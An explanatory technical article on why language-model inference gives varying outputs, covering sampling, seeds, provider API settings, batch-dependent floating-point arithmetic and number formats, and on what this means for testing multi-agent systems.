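# Nondeterminism in language-model inference and the reproducibility of tests on multi-agent systems

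## What a repeatable test assumes and how language models break it

A language model is a program that replies to a prompt by continuing the text one small piece at a time. Inference means running a trained model, and it is nondeterministic when the same prompt can lead to different replies. Many programs now contain a language model, and some contain several that send each other messages. Developers have to test these programs, but ordinary software testing assumes that the same input gives the same output.

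Regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after every edit, assumes that the same code and input always produce the same result. If the result changes while the input stays the same, the code must have changed. Suppose a developer tests a function that computes sales tax, and the test passes on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague edits the code and the test fails. Nobody needs to run the test again to know that the edit caused the failure.

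Every test also needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether it passes or fails. For the tax function, the oracle checks that the output equals a known amount. Often nobody has worked out the right answer, so the oracle compares the output with what the program returned last time. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such an oracle assumes the existing code is correct, so it can detect a change but not whether the change introduced a fault or fixed one.

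A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others while the code stays the same. In ordinary software, the cause is usually a slow network or two processes that finish in an unpredictable order. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of the subject, cites a report that around 16% of Google's tests were flaky. Engineers treat such a test as broken and try to repair it, but when the program includes a language model, the variation may be part of how the product is meant to work.

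### From a prompt to a token

A component called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model processes the whole sequence and arrives at a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. It then compares *h* with a stored list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the token's logit:

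*z_i* = *w_i* · *h* + *b_i*

Here *w_i* is the stored list for token *i*, and *b_i* is a constant learned in training. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with the prompt "refund order please", a vocabulary of four tokens and *h* = (1.0, 0.5). The token "lookup_order" has the stored list (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. By the same sum "escalate_case" gets 1.35, "ask_clarify" 1.0 and "deny_request" −1.0. (A real tokenizer would split these names into smaller pieces.)

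Logits are scores, and another component, the decoder, uses them to pick a token. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, here "lookup_order", which has a logit margin of 1.15 over the runner-up. A sampling decoder converts the four logits into probabilities of roughly 64, 20, 14 and 2 percent and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are.

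The chosen token then goes onto the end of the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. This repeats until the reply is complete. Every token is therefore part of the input for all the tokens after it, so if two replies differ in their fifth token, the model has different input for the sixth token and every token after that.

Most developers send their prompts to an inference server, a program that runs this loop for them. It holds the model in the memory of GPUs (processors built for parallel arithmetic), accepts requests from many users and returns the tokens. To save time, the server processes requests in batches, cuts long prompts into chunks and reuses intermediate results from text it has already processed. In *Vosti*, a paper on an inference server designed for repeatability, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) state that such choices may affect speed but should not change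 the logits.

### From a model to a system of agents

An agent, in the definition that Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) uses, is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A tool can be a web search, a database query or a program that issues refunds. Hydari and Iqbal write one round of the loop as

*S_r* → *Y_r* → *A_r* → *O_r* → *S_(r+1)*

The state *S_r* at round *r* consists of the user's goal, the conversation, any stored or retrieved material, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The surrounding program turns this state into a prompt, and the model generates the output *Y_r*. A parser converts that output into an action *A_r*, such as a lookup of order A173. The tool returns an observation *O_r*, the program adds it to the state, and the next round starts.

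A run is one complete execution on one task. Its trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that testers must examine the trajectory because many failures are visible only there. An agent can misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until dozens of steps later.

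A multi-agent system joins several such loops. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans the work, creates subagents that search in parallel, and compiles their findings into an answer. In other systems, the agents form a committee and exchange messages before reaching a joint decision. In both designs, one model's output becomes part of another model's prompt.

This makes "the same input" harder to define. When a tester types the same request twice, the agent may have retrieved a different document the second time, or a database row may have changed. Even for a single model call, what counts as the input is open to dispute. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, note that if the input includes every request in the server's batch, the server may well be a deterministic function of its input, even though each user still sees replies vary. They adopt the perspective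 of the user, who neither sees nor controls the other requests. That seems right for testing, since a tester is in the same position.

Prompts complicate testing further. Developers write long, standing instructions for each agent, and Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) observe in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that these are input for the model but part of the software for the developer. Editing an instruction is therefore a code change, even if no conventional code has changed.

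### Oracles for answers that may vary

Checking whether an output equals an expected one is a poor test for free text, because no tester can list all the acceptable answers. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. The ways of reaching an answer also vary. Anthropic describes the traditional expectation as a fixed path from input to output, and reports that its agents may take quite different valid paths from the same starting point, with one consulting three sources and another ten.

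So testers loosen the rule. They check that the reply contains a required fact or that the order database ended up in the right state, or they have a second language model grade the text. A looser rule accepts legitimate variation but may also accept some errors, so testers have to judge how loose it should be for each task.

Even with a loose rule, checking one run gives a verdict only on that run. Dobslaw and colleagues call this kind of check an atomic oracle and contrast it with an aggregated oracle, which runs the same test several times and combines the verdicts. How to combine them depends on the requirement. If the output must be in a fixed data format because another program will read it, a violation in any run should fail the test. If the requirement is only that the reply should be polite, a majority of polite runs may be enough.

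### Two hundred nearly reliable tests

Small failure rates do a surprising amount of damage once there are many tests. Suppose a team has 200 tests for its agents, and each passes 99.5% of the time. The suite passes only if all 200 pass together. If the tests fail independently of one another, the probability of that is

0.995^200 ≈ 0.367

or about 37%. Nearly two suite runs in three fail, and nobody has touched the system.

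A failed suite is then only weak evidence of a defect. Even if a defect made the suite fail every time, failure would be only about 1.6 times (1/0.633) as likely with the defect as without it. For the suite to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to pass about 99.97% of the time.

This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If they all came from the same few bad minutes on a server, they would occur in the same suite runs, and in the extreme case the suite would pass 99.5% of the time. The pass rates of real suites presumably lie between the two figures.

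The common workaround is to rerun any failed test and accept a pass on the second attempt. That brings the independent case back to about 99.5%, but it also hides defects. An edit that makes an agent fail in half its runs now passes its test three times out of four. A retry is also a lenient aggregated oracle, because it requires only one success in two attempts.

### Four levels of repeatability

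In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) distinguishes three levels of repeatability: identical tokens, stable task results and stable statistics. Verma advises teams to specify the level they need before they run anything. The formal work on inference servers adds a stricter level, identical logits.

Logits are identical when every score at every step agrees to the last binary digit. Qin and colleagues define deterministic inference at this level. For a fixed model and deployment, requests with the same prompt and the same sampler state (the seed and settings that fix which token a random draw selects) must always produce bitwise-identical logits at corresponding positions. Identical tokens follow by induction. Two requests that start with the same text and sampler state get the same logits, so they select the same token. Adding that token to both texts keeps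 them equal, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Engineers can use this level to check whether the server computed the same thing regardless of what else it was doing at the time.

Requiring identical text is less strict than requiring identical logits. If the logit for "lookup_order" is 2.4999 on a second run, greedy decoding still picks it, and the reply does not change. A developer can compare the text to check whether a particular failure is reproducible word for word. Verma assigns this level of repeatability to audits and to finding the edit that introduced a bug. For an agent, the whole trajectory must match, including tool results, which is the goal of exact replay.

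At the level of identical outcomes, the oracle must return the same verdict each time, but the wording and the route may differ. This level suits a user who wants to know whether the refund will go through again if the same request comes in tomorrow. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) distinguishes between which tools an agent calls and in what order, the arguments it passes to them, and the final text. Two runs can differ in all three and still both count as successes, so matching verdicts are not enough for an auditor who has to approve the procedure as well as the result. Verma's version of this level is slightly looser because it allows a task's score to vary within a tolerance fixed in advance.

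An identical distribution of outcomes is the weakest of the four levels. Individual runs may succeed or fail, but the rates stay the same. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs this week and 80% next week fully meets this level, although two independent runs of it will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). After an update, a product owner usually wants to know whether the system as a whole has become better or worse, which requires comparing these rates over many runs.

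With the sampler state, the tool results and the oracle all fixed, each level implies the next, but no level implies the one before it. Joshi and colleagues sort the levels differently, placing "semantic stability" below a stable distribution. Their term covers meaning that survives small changes of input as well as repeated queries, and a tester has reason to keep these two properties apart. They also argue against making bitwise repetition the default aim, because a language model represents a distribution over replies and a single fixed reply conceals it. This is a fair objection to judging a model by one output, but a weaker one when a developer needs to reproduce a crash.

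None of the four levels requires the answer to be right. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this about their own definition, which a server could meet while computing the wrong logits every time. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, a 2026 study of constraints on agents, scores task success separately because "a run can be deterministic and wrong, or correct and non-reproducible".

### Repeatability and stability

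A system is repeatable if it behaves the same way when given the same input again, and stable if it also does so when the input changes slightly in a way that shouldn't matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate dimensions, called consistency and robustness, and illustrates robustness with a customer who writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". An agent that cancels the subscription every time it gets the first wording and does nothing every time it gets the second is repeatable but unstable. A test that uses only the first wording will always pass, so customers who use the second will discover the failure before the developers do.

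Three causes of varying results need separate treatment, because fixing one may not fix the others. Random sampling is deliberate. The decoder draws each token from a set of probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any step. Load-dependent arithmetic is a side effect of serving many users at once. The other requests in a batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and rounding then shifts the logits slightly. Prompt wording affects stability, and rewording a request can change the result even on a fully deterministic server, because the model receives a different sequence of tokens.

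## Random sampling of tokens: temperature, seeds and provider settings

To sample a token at random, the decoder first turns the logits into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, in which *T* is the temperature:

*p_i* = exp(*z_i* / *T*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Take three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 6.69 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07. At a temperature of 0.1, each logit is multiplied by ten before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become about 0.73, 0.27 and practically 0.

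The ratio of A's probability to B's depends only on the logit margin and the temperature, since *p_A* / *p_B* = exp(margin / *T*). With a margin of 0.1, A is 1.1 times as likely as B at a temperature of 1 and 2.7 times as likely at 0.1. Even at 0.01, the decoder would still pick B about once in 22,000 draws. A small reduction in temperature can make unlikely tokens very rare, but a near tie needs a much lower temperature before the decoder almost always picks the leading token.

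A temperature of exactly 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, which is meant to remove the random draw. Replies from rented models still vary at this setting, mainly because the logits change with the load on the server, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines.

Two other settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* tokens with the highest probabilities. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches *p*. At a temperature of 1, A and B have a combined probability of 0.93, so a decoder with top-p set to 0.9 drops C and rescales the other two to about 0.525 and 0.475.

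### How a seed fixes the draw

A computer's random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that starts from an integer, called the seed, and calculates a long series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series.

For each token, the decoder takes the next number in the series, *u*, which lies between 0 and 1. It lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains *u*. In the example, at a temperature of 1, A covers 0 to 0.4902, B covers 0.4902 to 0.9337, and C covers the rest. If *u* is 0.489, the decoder picks A.

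Suppose that on a second run the logit for A is 1.99 instead of 2.0. The boundary between A and B moves from 0.4902 to 0.4877. The seed is the same, so *u* is still 0.489, but it now falls in B's range, and the reply continues from B instead of A.

The boundary moved by 0.0025, so about one draw in 400 would land between the old and new boundaries and produce a different token. If every token in a 400-token reply were as close a choice as this one and its boundary shifted by as much, the chance of at least one change would be about 63%. Real replies presumably contain many tokens for which one candidate is much more likely than the others, which would lower the figure.

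Greedy decoding would have picked A both times, because A still leads by 0.09. Its choice changes only when a shift is larger than the logit margin, whereas a seeded draw can change after any shift. Lowering the temperature to a value above 0 can make a change more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the same shift moves the boundary from 0.731 to 0.711, eight times as far, and about one draw in 50 falls between those values. For tokens with a wide margin, a low temperature makes a change less likely.

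The same seed can also give a different reply if the settings change. If the random number *u* is 0.6, the decoder picks B at a temperature of 1 but A at 0.1. A seed repeats only the random numbers, so the reply repeats only if the probabilities are also the same, as they would be on a server with deterministic inference and unchanged settings.

### Seeds and what providers promise about them

Most agent developers access a provider's model through an API and can control only the settings it accepts. OpenAI's older API, Chat Completions, accepts a seed. In *Advanced usage*, as it stood in June 2026, OpenAI says developers can get "(mostly) deterministic" outputs by keeping the seed, the prompt and all other settings the same. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration of its servers, and warns that replies may differ when the code differs. In a guide from November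 2023, OpenAI said there was a small chance of a different reply even when the request and the code both match.

Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, was more pessimistic in December 2025. It said that some variation is "not uncommon" even with the same seed and fingerprint, and that requests with a higher length limit are generally less repeatable. This fits the arithmetic above, since a longer reply involves more draws that could cross a boundary.

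OpenAI may be phasing out its seed parameter. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reports that the newer Responses API has no seed and that Chat Completions marks its seed as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (November 2026 version) requires the Responses API for tool calls on GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model. If the user is right, nobody can set a seed for a tool-using agent that runs on Astra.

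Google also accepts a seed, but Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, as of July 2026, describes repetition only as a "best effort". Anthropic appears to offer no seed. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference entry for its Ruby library, listed none among the request settings in April 2026. Anthropic's *Method*, the entry for temperature, warned in February that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0. None of the three companies, then, promises identical text or logits.

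### Newer models that refuse a temperature

The temperature setting is disappearing from the newest models. Most of these can reason, meaning they generate a passage of working before the answer. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much working the model does, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they never accept a temperature. Requests that use reasoning can't return token probabilities either, so a tester can't see how close the second most likely token was to the most likely one.

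The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message showing that the earlier GPT-5 nano rejected a temperature of 0.1 and allowed only the default of 1. Anthropic's newer models have similar restrictions. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the AWS specification *Claude Fable 5* requires developers to leave temperature at 1.0 or unset. When Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, it warned in its *Claude Platform release notes* that requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k could return an error.

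Google's transition is gentler but riskier for testers. It deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a log of changes to developer documentation. Google ignores the three settings from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, and plans to return an error in future generations of models. In October, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still told developers to delete the settings.

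An error message stops the test, so somebody has to deal with it. If the API instead ignores the setting, a test suite written for temperature 0 keeps running with random sampling, and neither the request nor the verdict shows it. Software between the developer and the API can cause the same problem. Agno, a framework for building agents, used to treat an explicit temperature of 0 on Claude models as if the developer had left the setting blank, so requests ran at the API's default of about 1.0. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes the fault and its repair. Users could easily have believed they were testing greedy decoding. A simple check is to send an open-ended prompt twenty times and count the different replies.

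In place of the old settings, Google advises developers to write explicit rules into the system instruction "to improve determinism". Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests adjusting the amount of reasoning or imposing a fixed data format. These measures may well make outcomes more consistent, but they do not make token sampling deterministic. Even if a format requires a "decision" field to contain either "approve" or "deny", the decoder will still choose between the two words at random.

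### When the provider changes something

A stored test result depends on the model, server configuration and default settings, all of which the provider can change without any edit by the developer. Suppose a team saves an agent's reply on Monday with a fixed seed, and the provider updates its servers overnight. The token probabilities shift slightly, one of the random draws now selects a different token, and the test fails on Tuesday. The team may then wrongly blame its latest edit. An update can also, by chance, cancel out a defect the team has just introduced, so that the test passes.

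Such updates are routine. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration of its servers "a few times a year". Cohere, a smaller provider, told developers in 2026 that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that "under-the-hood" updates may invalidate the seed.

Providers can also change their defaults. In late May 2025, according to its *Release Notes*, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool errors. Requests that didn't set top-p then drew from a slightly shorter list of tokens. The removed tokens together had at most about 1% of the probability at each step, which corresponds to up to five tokens in a 500-token reply. Developers could restore the old behaviour by setting top-p to 0.999. This is a good reason to state every setting explicitly in a test, although doing so no longer helps with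 models that reject top-p.

When a provider hosts a whole agent, it may also choose the agent's model. In July 2026 Google made Gemini 3.6 Flash the default model of its Antigravity agent, but the agent's identifier in Google's code examples still ended in "05-2026". A developer who called the agent by that name without specifying a model would then have started getting the new model. Google has since changed the default again, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

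Deliberately switching to a new model can also change default settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request with no effort setting runs at medium effort, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. If a test starts to fail after the switch, the cause may be the new model or the lower effort.

Testers can rerun tests on an old model through Anthropic's API only until Anthropic retires it. After that, requests to the model fail, though the stored results remain as a record. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice before a retirement. On 30 September 2026, it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November.

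To distinguish most provider changes from its own, a team can keep the old version of its agent and run both versions on the same day against the same service. If the old version now fails too, the latest edit probably didn't cause the failure. If the team has only a stored result from the old version, it can't tell whether its own change or the provider's caused the difference.

### Testing at temperature 0 and deploying at 1

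Where an API still accepts temperature 0, using it for tests makes the results vary less and a change easier to spot. But if the product runs at the default temperature, the tests measure a different system from the one that customers use.

In the refund example, the token "lookup_order" had a probability of about 64%, and three other actions shared the rest. Greedy decoding always picks "lookup_order", so the test always passes if looking up the order is the only correct first step. At a temperature of 1, however, the deployed agent starts with a wrong action in about 36% of its runs. The test result can also be too low. With the logits 2.0, 1.9 and 0, the test always fails if B is the correct token, although the deployed agent picks B 44% of the time. Repeating the test at temperature 0 would not reveal either discrepancy.

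Temperature may also affect how well a model reasons over a whole task. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a developer on Google's forum quotes the company's warning that lower values may affect reasoning, but disagrees with it because the model kept making unwanted changes to code at 1.0. The evidence here is a vendor's advice and one developer's experience, so a team would do better to measure its own tasks at both 1.0 and a lower temperature.

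Setting the temperature to 0 for greedy decoding can change more than how tokens are sampled. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none", so a test at temperature 0 also tests the model without reasoning. Since 3 November 2026, Anthropic has listed text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as carrying a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as machine-made, but text from requests with a non-default temperature might lack it. A test at temperature 0 may therefore examine unmarked text while customers receive marked text.

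Temperature 0 is the right setting for a test when the product runs at 0. It is also useful for testing the conventional code around the model, such as the parser that turns a reply into a refund request. The model gives fewer distinct replies at this setting, which makes a fault in that code easier to isolate, and such a test does not need to reproduce how often customers see each reply.

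## Why the same request gives different numbers on a busy server

The shifts in the logits that make replies vary at temperature 0 come from the way computers round numbers when they add them.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three significant digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit, but their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer rounds it to 1250.

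Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose the same three-digit computer adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because 0.1 + 1e20 is rounded to 1e20 (a 1 followed by twenty zeros). With the brackets moved, 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that moving the brackets can change the result.

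Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and summed them after each shuffle. They got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. The order of addition can change results throughout a language model's computation, because each logit is a sum of many products, often thousands, and so are most of the numbers used to compute it.

### The random-thread explanation

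A GPU divides its work among many small processors, or cores, that run at the same time. According to a common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive, so the order of addition changes from run to run. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes a passage from it as an example.

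Horace He, who wrote the analysis for Thinking Machines, disagrees. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, although many cores were working in parallel. The order in which cores finish matters only if a kernel uses atomic adds, instructions that add each result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. He argues that a typical forward pass, the computation from text to logits, contains no atomic adds. There are usually enough separate sums that each core can compute whole sums by itself. When a kernel must divide one sum among several cores, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed.

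If He is right, a forward pass should repeat exactly for the same batch and may change for a different one. Khan and Kumar R (2026) tested both cases in *Vega-Fafnir* with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a single GPU. None of the replies changed when they reran 60 prompts in the same way, but 104 of 150 replies changed within 128 tokens when they processed prompts in batches of four instead of one at a time. Users can't choose their batch, so the replies they get vary.

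He's argument doesn't cover operations that combine results from several GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, say these are often nondeterministic. They also say that thread scheduling causes variation in some kernels that split a sum into parts. Random timing may therefore contribute on some servers, but Khan and Kumar R's results show that replies can change without it.

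### How load changes the order of a sum

When a server receives more requests, it puts more of them into each batch. The batch size determines the shape of the matrices that the GPU processes, and the software chooses a kernel, or a way of dividing the work within a kernel, that is fast for that shape. Dividing the work differently changes the reduction order, which changes the last bits of the logits. The same can happen on other processors, such as CPUs.

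Thinking Machines demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because its large positive and negative products nearly cancel out. The difference is the same every time the script runs on the same machine.

Normalisation is the simplest operation in which this happens. It rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, usually by dividing them by their root mean square, so the kernel has to add up their squares. In a large batch, each core can process a whole list. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each list among several cores and then adds their partial sums. Splitting the list changes how the additions are grouped, like adding 4 and 4 together before adding them to 1230 instead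 of adding them one at a time.

For matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the table of results into tiles and assigns each tile to a core. A table of 1,024 by 1,024 results makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The kernel can then use split-K, in which several cores each add up part of every sum and an extra step combines the parts. The shape of the matrices determines whether a kernel uses split-K and how many parts it divides the sums into (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-42*). Small batches may also use different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order internally.

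Attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier text, adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. The server caches the numbers needed for this, called keys and values. While a model is generating a reply, each request has only one new token to process at a time, so the main way to share the work among the cores is to divide the long list of stored tokens. This method is called split-KV. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) prints code from one split-KV kernel in which the number of parts depends on the batch size. For long texts, the kernel's formula gives nine parts in a batch of 8 and five in a batch of 16. AI agents wrote the kernels in this study. Bao and colleagues confirmed batch dependence in 19 of the 83 kernels for which batch size could matter.

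Cutting a long prompt into chunks (chunked prefill) and reusing stored results (prefix caching) can also change the order of addition in attention. Suppose a kernel processes text in blocks of 32 tokens, so that a text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new, and adds up five partial sums instead of four. Other users' traffic can affect this because it helps determine what is still in the cache.

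A busier server isn't necessarily less accurate. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that the typical size of the shift varied by only 3% between batches of 2 and batches of 64. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, probably because the library used one reduction order for all three. For some text lengths, including 512 tokens, the logit margins were the same at every batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, more than half the margins changed in batches of 8 and 16, but none did in batches of 32.

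Testers can therefore easily overestimate how repeatable a system is. A tester who happens to use texts of 512 tokens may conclude that the server always returns the same numbers. Likewise, a hundred test runs on a quiet server at night may all use the same reduction order, and that order may first change when customers arrive in the morning.

### From one changed token to a different reply

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

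All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the model gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the variation must have arisen later, because those 992 texts still agreed at this point but no complete text appeared more than 78 times. When the company repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batching had caused the differences. The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence of how many versions other prompts or models would produce.

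Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests at six per second so that the server batched them. They compared the two sets of replies, each 512 tokens long, to see how far they matched. In the 80 requests the paper plots, the first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some replies matched all the way through. After the first changed token, most replies differed again almost immediately.

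Token agreement should drop once the two texts differ, but part of the drop comes from comparing them position by position. If one reply contains an extra word, every later token shifts and may count as different even if the rest of the wording is the same. Near-zero token agreement therefore doesn't imply that the replies disagree in substance.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by counting changes only up to the first difference in each reply. In five models, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. If each token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, a 500-token reply would have a 92% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.995^500). Khan and Kumar R's result fits the measured range, because a rate of about 0.9% per token would change 69% of replies within 128 tokens.

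Longer replies probably diverge more often mainly because they contain more tokens that could change. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that small errors accumulate as the model generates tokens, but Chu and colleagues found no accumulation. They compared the cached keys and values with those from a reference run, and the distance between the two stayed flat until the first changed token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it then jumped to more than 40 times its previous level.

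### When a shift can change a token

A shift in the logits changes the reply only if it puts a different token in first place. Let *z_1* be the highest logit, *z_2* the second highest and *m* the logit margin between them. Suppose that a different reduction order moves each logit by at most *e*, up or down. The worst case for the leading token is that its own logit falls by *e* while the runner-up's rises by *e*. The new margin is then

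(*z_1* − *e*) − (*z_2* + *e*) = *m* − 2*e*

If *m* is greater than 2*e*, the margin stays positive and greedy decoding picks the same token. Lower-ranked tokens can't overtake it either, because they start further behind. A margin smaller than 2*e* can reverse, and a margin of exactly 2*e* can shrink to a tie, which the software has to break by some rule. In the refund example, "lookup_order" led by 1.15, so the two logits would each have to move at least 0.575 toward each other. For tokens A and B, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9, a shift of 0.05 in each would be enough.

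A small margin between the leading token's logit and a rival's makes a change of token possible but not certain, because the margin stays the same if both logits rise by the same amount. According to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the rival takes over exactly when its logit gains on the leader's by more than the original margin.

Measurements agree well with this account. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined 32,640 token choices by a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Batching changed 62 of them, all with margins below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the choices were that close, and about 96% of those stayed the same. In Khan and Kumar R's experiments, all 296 first differences occurred at margins of 0.375 or less. Their model used a number format with rounding steps eight times as large, which would account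 for most of the difference between the two thresholds.

In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the replacement token was always among the top three candidates. But in the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 10% of the replacements came from outside the top 50, which suggests that some of its logits shifted much further than a change in the last bits would explain.

Even when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, it is hard to predict which will score higher. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, adjusted the internal representation of "The capital of France is" until two tokens were nearly tied. They then changed it in tiny steps across a grid and recorded which token scored higher at each point. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the grid broke up into hundreds of separate patches, with no clean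 boundary between the two tokens.

### Number formats

The size of the shift depends heavily on how many binary digits of precision the number format stores, because each additional digit halves the distance between neighbouring numbers. Servers commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 digits. FP16, another 16-bit format, stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23.

BF16 is coarse enough to produce exact ties. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range are either equal or differ by at least 0.125. In a case from Yuan and colleagues, a model chose between "know" and "have". On one setup, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, which corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125. On another, the two probabilities were nearly equal, with "have" higher.

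Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran one model in all three formats. The smallest shift they observed was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios (2^3 and 2^13) are the ones expected from the number of binary digits in each format. Out of 32,640 choices, batching changed 320 in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with greedy decoding on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the mathematics competition AIME 2024 had a standard deviation across the setups of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth more than 3 points, but a larger set of mathematics problems showed the same pattern. Over 90% of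 the replies diverged in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied much less on AIME, with standard deviations below 2 points.

Switching formats alone can change a reply. Du and colleagues ran six models in BF16 and in FP16 on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of the greedy replies differed. Repeated runs within either format gave identical replies. How much this matters to a test depends on the task. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote short programs, only 26% of them had matching text across formats, but 98% had the same test result. On school-level mathematics problems, 19% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

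The evidence on precision is strong, since separate groups found the same ordering and the measured ratios match the arithmetic. However, none of these groups tested a model with more than about 12 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues list the lack of tests on models above 70 billion as a gap in their work.

### Different GPUs and more of them

Different types of GPU use different instructions for multiplying matrices, so they may add the same numbers in different orders. There is less direct evidence that GPU type affects replies than that precision does, because Yuan and colleagues varied several things at once. In a separate comparison with one model, they found slightly more variation in token probabilities on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S.

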